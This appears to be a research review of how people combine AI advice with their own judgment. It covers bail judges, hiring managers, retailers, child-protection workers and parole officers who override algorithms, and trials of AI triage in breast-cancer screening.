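The weights can be compared with those of the fact-checkers. Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers to a question. A person's own evidence favours "yes" by 3 to 1, and the AI's separate evidence favours "no" by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of "yes", so the person should side with the AI. In both studies' models, people in effect raise each set of odds to a power before multiplying. A power of 1 is correct, and a lower power gives the evidence too little weight.

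| | Weight on own evidence | Weight on the AI | Estimated chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of both | 1 | 1 | 43% |
| Fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 66% |
| Radiologists | 0.88 | 0.26 | 65% |

Both groups would wrongly overrule the AI by almost the same margin. The fact-checkers would do so mainly because they overrate their own evidence, and the radiologists mainly because they give little weight to the AI's evidence.

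The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both notice the same shadow on an X-ray and have no other evidence. If the odds of disease were even beforehand, and the shadow is three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, the chance of disease is now 75%. A radiologist who treats the AI's finding as new evidence and gives it full weight would multiply 3 by 3, get odds of 9 to 1, and put the chance at 90%.

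Double-counting can also push an estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although correct use of the AI's figure would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain this by itself, because people would still adjust their estimates in the right direction, just not far enough.

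Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out what double-counting implies as AI improves. An AI's advice helps if the new information in it outweighs the harm from people misusing it. If people and the AI know mostly different things, even a weak AI helps. If their knowledge overlaps moderately, people perform worse with a weak AI's advice and better with a stronger one's. If it overlaps heavily, having the AI advise people is never the best choice, and the work should pass straight from people alone to the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually outperforms people using its advice, unless they get better at using it.

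It is unclear why the radiologists and the fact-checkers erred in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Feedback may also explain the difference, because the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and may have learned from it how far to trust the AI. The two studies also estimated people's own evidence differently, which could account for part of the disagreement.

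Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide X-rays between radiologists and AI when checking for one common finding, assuming $10 of radiologist time per case. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases and should decide most of those without seeing the AI's probability.

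### Dividing the work

The fact-checking experiment gives the best evidence that dividing cases between people and AI improves results, because every participant worked under all five policies in random order. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points compared with having people decide every case while seeing the AI's probability.

The meta-analyses provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the 2026 data, experiments in which people and AI did different parts of the work showed more augmentation and more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. In the 2024 data, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain over the better partner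 was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

People are most useful when they know something the AI does not. Giving the radiologists the patient's history cut their average error by 4%, but giving them the AI's probabilities did not reduce it significantly. A shop could apply this by escalating refunds that depend on something only a clerk can find out, such as what a colleague promised the customer by phone.

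### Letting people learn from results

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether people had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback in any condition.

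| Conditions | Effect sizes | Average synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 |

An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing to someone who never finds out it was wrong. With feedback, people can learn which explanations go with correct answers. This would also help explain why explanations on their own made no difference in the 2024 analysis.

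The evidence is still limited. None of the 74 studies compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, and the figure of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The fact-checkers remained overconfident even though they had feedback after every statement. In three studies with records of every decision, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI only when something in the task indicated when the AI was likely to be right.

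Reviewers may find it harder to learn at work than people do in a laboratory, because they see the outcomes of only some decisions and so miss many of their mistakes. To help them learn, the shop would have to investigate a sample of decisions and tell them the results, preferably in periodic summaries.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious way to stop people from copying an AI's answer is to ask them to commit to their own before they see it. Amin and colleagues mention this only indirectly, among research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think about its recommendations. Answering first should protect against reduced effort, but it does nothing about overconfidence and could make it worse if people then defend their first answer. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that people who received AI recommendations kept giving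 weight to their own initial assessments, although the AI was often more accurate.

The radiology experiment partly tests whether judging a case before seeing the AI's output helps. One group of 35 radiologists read 50 cases alone and then read them again with the AI's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights in the table above from this group and from 33 radiologists who had read each case with and without the AI, weeks apart. Judging first therefore probably did not stop the radiologists from discounting the AI or double-counting. The experiment did not randomly assign radiologists to judge first or to see the AI's output from the start, so it cannot show whether the order helped a little.

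A stronger reason for collecting a first judgment is that software can then combine it with the AI's. Berger and colleagues describe synergy as well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgments statistically. The radiology study measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The AI scored 0.85, and a formula that combined its probability with the radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88. The radiologists had useful information to add, but they lost its benefit when they combined the judgments themselves.

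This arrangement requires a person to judge every case that the formula covers, and people who know that the formula will dilute their estimates may start to exaggerate them. In fact-checking, letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest took less than half as much of people's time as this approach and was only about 0.4 percentage points less accurate.

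## Do judges, managers and caseworkers improve on the algorithms they can override?

In bail courts and in hiring, people who overrode an algorithm usually made the results worse. Child-protection workers and some retail staff did better. All of them saw the algorithm's recommendation and could override it, so the studies show what professionals do with real cases and with information the algorithm didn't have.

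### Bail judges

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm used facts such as age and criminal record to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with the highest score for new arrests, about 16% of cases.

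The judges read a short report with the scores, the recommendation and details the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges or an officer's note about mental illness. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

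Those overrides are difficult to check because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to detain. Judges also differ in strictness. A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if that judge is no better at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

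Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 18% of those released commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores, but the judge jailed some of them, so nobody knows whether those defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Other judges' decisions help to estimate this, because the court assigns cases almost at random and every judge sees similar defendants. If judges who release 90% of this low-scoring group see 14% misconduct among those they release, and judges who release 95% see 15%, extending a straight line through those rates gives 16% for a judge who releases all of them. The judge's 18% is then two percentage points worse than the algorithm's estimated 16%.

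The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs to match every judge's release rate, and then adjusted individual judges' results for chance. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or 24 more defendants with a missed court date or new arrest for every 1,000 released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

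These figures depend on the extrapolation. If we instead assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The extrapolation seems reasonable because defendants' characteristics were balanced across judges, many judges released nearly everyone at most score cut-offs, and several ways of extrapolating gave similar answers.

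### What the better judges did differently

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience, although the weaker judges were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed mainly in how they used the information the algorithm lacked.

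The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and not enough to the aggravating factors that officers had noted. When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better ones did, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

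Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. The better judges' release rate did not fall.

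Even with more than three years of data, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best tenth, so a court couldn't reliably limit overrides of the algorithm to those judges.

"Better" also has a narrow meaning here. Because the comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, it cannot show whether that judge jails too many people or too few. It doesn't count the job or home that a defendant may lose while in jail. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they depend partly on where police look. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the judges were pursuing some other reasonable aim, and found similar results when they counted only violent arrests, weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, or looked separately at defendants of different races and ages.

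### The position of the line changes decisions

The bail judges' release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Some of that drop may be a response to the score itself, because the judges also saw a 6 instead of a 5.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment to isolate the effect of the recommendation, which bail judges received in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright argues that recommendations change a decision's consequences for the judge as well as the judge's view of the risk. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame if that person commits a crime.

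Whoever sets the cut-off therefore changes some decisions without giving the judge any new information. An override rate is also harder to interpret, because a judge may follow a recommendation out of caution rather than agreement.

Judges' overrides can affect groups of defendants differently. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier paper by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

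### Hiring managers

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed, which mattered because the median worker left after 99 days and the firms had to pay for training that often took several weeks.

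The test itself was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. The researchers counted how often each of 445 managers made an exception, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. They compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, new workers stayed 6% to 7% less time. Locations that made many exceptions also gained less from the test, and those with a rate one standard deviation above average lost more than half of the benefit.

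The study was not an experiment, and its data recorded hires but not job offers. If all the green applicants had turned a manager down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception. To check the managers' choices more directly, the researchers compared applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer than the reds. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against exceptions is therefore strongest for applicants rated red, the worst rating.

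At the firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, so faster work does not appear to have made up for shorter service. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgment may be worth more for skilled jobs or for work in teams.

### Retail staff and forecasters

Two field experiments with parts retailers had opposite results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a chain that sells replacement car parts. Its software flagged products to remove from particular stores, and its merchants, the staff who manage the product range, could keep them. For each product, the chain followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decisions in the rest.

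The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that software has little sales history for a growing product, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more.

In the second experiment, merchants could adjust the software's demand forecast, which the software then used to manage the stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this increased profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software. It may be better to let people correct a system's inputs than its decisions. For example, a merchant who hears that a large garage is about to open can adjust the forecast to reflect that and leave the calculation to the software. The experiments differed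 in other ways too, so they don't prove this.

A person who adjusts forecasts also adds some random error, which the useful part of the adjustments has to outweigh. If e is the software's error and a is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the error in the adjusted forecast is

var(e) + var(a) + 2 × cov(e, a).

The covariance, cov(e, a), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Adjustments reduce the variance of the forecast error only if twice the covariance is negative and larger in size than var(a). In the second experiment, var(a) was 2,361 and twice the covariance was −4,130, so the adjustments cut the variance by about 1,770.

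Nearly all of the extra profit came from the products that had earned the most in the previous year. The table uses figures from the study's appendix, in which Kesavan and colleagues ranked 17,476 products by gross margin.

| Products whose forecasts merchants adjust | Gain as a share of the gain from adjusting all products |
|---|---|
| Top 10% by margin | 66% |
| Top 20% | 97% |
| Top 30% | 107% |
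| All | 100% |

Restricting merchants to the top 30% would have earned slightly more than letting them adjust everything, because their changes to some of the less profitable products lost money. This supports a review threshold based on the amount at stake. The 30% cut-off needs testing on new data, since the researchers found it in the same data they used to measure the gain.

Evidence from forecasting more generally is less favourable to human adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Reductions usually helped, especially large ones, while increases were more likely to do harm. This may be because people raise forecasts when they hope to sell more, but need a definite reason to make a large cut.

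Fildes and colleagues found little sign that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. The forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. A statistical correction for their biases improved the forecasts they had adjusted, so a company may be able to keep some of the benefit of human judgment and remove part of the error.

Kesavan and colleagues, however, measured both accuracy and profit and found that a more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily earn more money. An adjustment that doesn't improve one could still improve the other.

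### Child-protection workers

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. Workers need a supervisor's approval not to investigate a report that scores 18 or more for the risk of a child being removed from home.

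During part of the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, often zeros in place of a family's real history. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores and looked at what the workers had done.

The workers corrected many of the errors. They investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited the families, they accepted for services more than half of the reports that should have scored higher and 15% of the others, so the workers seem to have had good reasons to doubt those scores.

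De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could do this because they still had the details of the call and could see the missing history in the county's records. The workers had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior staff who had made decisions without them. This suggests that a fault like the one in Allegheny County might do more harm once the senior staff have left, though it does not show which group was right.

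The study treats the corrected score as the right answer, so it shows that people can partly repair a broken algorithm, but not that they can improve on a working one. Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low, but they seldom corrected scores that were too high, except in the top range.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county. Teams of about five workers saw a risk score for some reported families, chosen at random from a sample of 4,681. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the trial avoids the usual problem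 of knowing outcomes only for investigated families.

The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. A high score means that a child is at risk, but another investigation may not help. For instance, a family with a long record may already be getting all the support the county can offer. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score saved them some of the work of searching through a family's history, and that they paid more attention to recent changes.

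The trial is strong evidence that workers do better with a score than without one. It is weaker evidence that they do better than the score alone, because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm made every decision. Such a group would have been impractical and illegal. Grimon and Mills used two methods to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that workers with the score would probably have done better, both in protecting children and in treating groups fairly.

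A similar tool seems to have had less influence in Douglas County, Colorado. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions there. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with the tool, they said that it relied too much on the past and lacked context. Workers in Grimon and Mills's trial used their knowledge of the context with good results, but the transcripts alone can't show whether the Douglas County caseworkers were right.

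### Parole officers

In Georgia, an algorithm scores people on parole from 1 to 10 and recommends one of three levels of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people whose scores were next to a boundary between two levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, the three-year rearrest rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower. When they chose lighter supervision, the rate did not clearly differ.

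Assamidanov and Powell take this as evidence of good judgment. But the officers chose whom to override, and the people they supervised more strictly were older on average and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences. Such people might have had fewer new arrests anyway, and the statistical controls may not fully account for this.

Stricter supervision might also reduce rearrests for almost anyone. In that case, the officers' choice of people would have added nothing, and the state could have got the same benefit by moving the algorithm's boundaries. To test the officers' judgment, the state would have to give the same number of extra strict-supervision places to people chosen by score and compare the results. The finding on lighter supervision is more useful in practice because, if it holds up, officers can save some of their time without more people being arrested.

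### When overrides help

People who override a system seem to help most when they know something relevant that it lacks, just as the radiologists did better when they had a patient's history. Merchants did well on growing products, and hotline workers could see records that had not reached the tool. But extra information is not enough, because all the bail judges had facts that the algorithm did not use, and most of them used those facts badly.

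Feedback probably matters too, as it seemed to in the laboratory. Hoffman and colleagues note that managers who work with the people they hire have more chances to correct mistaken beliefs, but the managers in their study generally did not supervise the new workers. Bail judges never find out what the defendants they detained would have done if released. The evidence is again only suggestive, because none of these studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Merchants can presumably see whether a product sells, yet those in the first retail experiment still lost money by keeping mature products.

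A shop could check whether its clerks' overrides rest on useful information by asking them to record any fact behind each override that the refund agent did not have. If an audit finds that overrides based on a new fact are usually right and the others are not, the shop should accept only overrides that include a new fact.

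## What happens when low-risk scans are never seen by a doctor?

A Spanish trial tested a form of breast screening in which radiologists never look at scans that an AI rates as low risk. This removed nearly two thirds of their reading, but among 31,301 women it missed 11 cancers that standard reading found. The AI also helped radiologists read the remaining scans, where they found enough extra cancers to more than make up for those missed, but they also recalled more healthy women for tests.

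### Two readers and a risk score

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one. In Norway, the two work independently, and if either sees anything suspicious, a meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that 7.2% of scans went to such a meeting in 2024. The programme recalled 3.2% of the women and found cancer in 0.63%, so more than 99% of the scans took two readings and led to no cancer diagnosis.

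Transpara, an AI system from ScreenPoint Medical, scores each scan from 1 to 10, with higher scores for scans more likely to show cancer. A screening programme can set a threshold on this score to decide how many radiologists read each scan. Three large studies gave low-risk scans different amounts of human review.

| Study | Low-risk scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC (Spain) | Scores 1–7: no radiologist | Scores 8–10: two radiologists with AI help |
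| MASAI (Sweden) | Scores 1–9: one radiologist with AI help | Score 10: two radiologists with AI help |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Tagged "normal" by a different AI: two radiologists | Two radiologists, with an alert if they pass a very suspicious scan |

### The Córdoba trial

AITIC, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, ran in Córdoba from March 2022 to January 2024. Every scan went through both strategies. Two radiologists read it without AI, as usual. Separately, the AI scored it, and a score of 7 or below made the result "normal" with no human reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives these results:

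| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

This was a non-inferiority trial, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 5%. The AI strategy easily met that standard for cancer detection, which rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), according to the abstract in Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). It did not meet the standard for recalls, which rose by 14.8%, because even the lower end of the confidence interval, 9.0%, was above the 5% margin. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers.

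The threshold of 7 seems to have come from a workload target and earlier data rather than an estimate of the harm of missing a cancer. The trial's registration, copied in Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, predicted that reading only scans above 7 would cut the workload by more than half without finding fewer cancers or recalling more women. A 2021 simulation by some of the same researchers probably influenced the choice. It applied an earlier version of the AI to 15,987 past examinations from Córdoba and treated the least suspicious as normal, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists?* For tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, *Mammography AI could sharply reduce radiology workload* reports that this would have cut the workload by 72.5% and recalls by 16.7%. Recalls did not fall in the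 trial.

### The cancers among the unread scans

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, standard reading alone found 24, and the AI strategy alone found 54. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in scans with a score of 7 or below. Radiologists read the other 13 with the AI's help but did not recall the women. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the AI to 54 missed without it. The like-for-like comparison is 24 to 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

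Eleven cancers among 19,917 unread scans is about one in 1,800. They were probably hard to see, since ScreenPoint reports that in 91% of these cases (10 of the 11), only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis scans. The rate was about one in every 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans, compared with one in 5,400 for ordinary mammograms, so a programme might want a lower threshold for tomosynthesis. But the numbers are small, and the trial could count a miss only if a standard reader found the cancer. The rate may be higher because standard readers could see cancers on tomosynthesis that they would have overlooked on an ordinary mammogram.

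In the AITIC trial, two radiologists read every scan that the AI had passed, but the trial still couldn't count cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed. Researchers usually look for these by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. AITIC couldn't compare interval cancers because every woman was screened with both strategies.

### Separating the unread scans from the AI's help

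AITIC left low-risk scans unread and gave readers the AI's help on the rest, but its paired results make it possible to separate the two effects roughly. If the standard readers had skipped the low-risk scans and read the rest as usual, they would have found 187 cancers instead of 198. The AI strategy found 228. Leaving scans unread therefore reduced the number of cancers found by 11, and reading the remaining scans with the AI's help added a net 41.

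The extra recalls must also come from the scans that radiologists read, because a low-risk scan counts as normal and can't lead to a recall. Going back to having radiologists read the low-risk scans would not prevent those extra recalls and would probably add more. It would be better to change how the AI helps with the other scans.

The AI's marks on the images may not explain all of the gain of 41. People are more willing to report a target when targets are more common, and about 2% of the scans that reached radiologists in the AI strategy led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% in standard reading.

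A cleaner experiment would randomly assign women to four groups, varying whether radiologists read the low-risk scans and whether they have AI help on the rest. AITIC compared only two of these combinations. To isolate the effect of removing review, researchers should provide the same AI help on higher-risk scans in both groups and leave low-risk scans unread in only one. To isolate the effect of AI help, they should have radiologists read every scan twice in both groups and see the AI's output in only one. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* comes close to the second design. Ten radiologists read every scan with AI support for a year, but the study enrolled women consecutively instead of randomising them.

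Another study design separates the AI's own reading from its influence on radiologists by not showing them the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study of this kind, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

A trial would have to be very large to show whether leaving low-risk scans unread increases interval cancers. Suppose that leaving scans unread misses 11 cancers per 31,301 women, as in Córdoba, and that all of them surface within two years. The interval cancer rate would then rise by about 0.35 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase over the rate in MASAI's AI group, a trial would need roughly 220,000 women in each group. A British trial of 700,000 women would be large enough, but the trial tests AI only as a replacement for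 the second reader, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

### Keeping one reader

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial mostly tested removing the second reader from low-risk scans. AI-supported screening required 44% fewer readings than double reading.

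*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, with 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The 12% reduction could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end was just below the 20% increase the trial allowed, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

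Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), but the trial reported these differences only descriptively.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338, compared with 262), but that the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82, compared with 93). Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. The next screening round would have found some of them, and others might never have harmed the woman. Finding cancers that would never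 have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. AITIC raises the same question, because its AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but only 10% more invasive cancers.

MASAI is good evidence that low-risk scans need only one reader, but it can't show that this reader is unnecessary. Gommers says in ecancer's report that the results do not support replacing radiologists.

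### Letting radiologists choose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women whose scans were read by 119 German radiologists from July 2021 to February 2023. The radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use an AI system made by the company Vara. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the system.

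The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be normal, the software's "safety net" showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer, though the second reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway.

Letting radiologists choose which program to read each scan in nearly spoiled the study. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their list of scans, and some read the tagged scans quickly in the AI software before switching to their usual program for the rest. Their usual program had better zoom and made suspicious cases easier to discuss with colleagues. The control group therefore received more of the suspicious scans, which made standard reading look better at finding cancer than it was.

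Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on their readers and the AI's tag. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the corrected rates were 6.7 and 5.7. The recall rate was 2.5% lower with AI, which could be chance. The correction held up in several checks, but it can't rule out that radiologists chose the AI for reasons the data did not record.

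In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists read 154,891 scans that the AI had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven across all scans in the group. Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which nobody read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

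Automation bias may explain part of the low yield. Readers in the AI group found one cancer per 7,700 tagged scans, while readers in the control group found one per 4,300. But the AI group recalled a slightly larger share of women from these scans, which does not suggest careless reading. The comparison also includes only 45 cancers.

### Moving the threshold

If radiologists in AITIC had read every scan twice, they would have done 39,834 more readings and found at most 11 more cancers. Scans tagged as normal in PRAIM took an average of 39 seconds each, so the extra readings would take about 430 hours, or 39 hours per cancer. Having one radiologist read each low-risk scan, as in MASAI, would take half as long. These single readers would find about 6 of the 11 cancers on average, because for 10 of them, only one of the two standard readers had noticed the cancer.

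Raising the threshold from 7 to 9 would leave only scans with a score of 10 for people to read. Two other studies allow a rough estimate of the effect. MASAI's 44% reduction in reading implies that about 12% of its scans scored 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening, found that version 1.7 of the AI, which AITIC also used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected.

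| AITIC threshold | Scans left unread | Readings | Cancers standard reading found among the unread scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62,602 | 0 |
| 7 (the trial) | 64% | 22,768 | 11 |
| 9 (estimate) | about 88% | about 7,500 | about 26 |

A threshold of 9 would also miss some of the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found. It should reduce recalls, but the trial gives no basis for estimating by how much. A newer version of the AI gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the Norwegian cancers, so the same threshold can miss a different number of cancers after a software update.

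In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated many thresholds on 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, using an AI that estimates the risk of cancer within a year. Radiologists had found 716 of the 864 cancers. The figures in the last column apply if radiologists, with fewer scans to read, would catch 30% of the cancers they had missed among the remaining scans. Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% only as an illustration.

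| Risk score below which scans go unread | Scans unread | Cancers that radiologists had found among them | False recalls avoided | Net extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 2,444 | none |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 4,109 | 45 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 5,803 | 121 |

Such cancers become more common with each further step. The first 36% of scans contain one per 1,400 scans, and those between the second and third thresholds contain one per 320. At the highest threshold, the scans radiologists still read contain only 66 cancers that they had missed, so even catching all 66 would not make up for the 141.

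Bernstein and colleagues call the 0.20 threshold mathematically optimal because it maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With cancer in 0.76% of scans, that rule counts one missed cancer as equal to sending about 131 healthy scans to a radiologist, which is roughly two hours of the radiologist's work at a minute per scan. Few patients would accept that trade-off, and a programme should choose its own weight for a missed cancer, as in the threshold formula.

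Extra recalls also offset some of the time saved by reading fewer scans. Hovda and colleagues estimate that each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, so AITIC's 220 extra recalls would use up about half of the 430 hours saved. In Norway, reading screening scans is only 9% of the work of radiologists at breast centres. If recalls there rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra work would exceed everything saved by replacing one of the two readers with AI.

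### What regulators allow

Leaving scans unread was still experimental in 2026. ScreenPoint stated in March that neither Transpara's clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration nor its European certificate covered this use. Both cover the software only as an aid for doctors who read the scan themselves.

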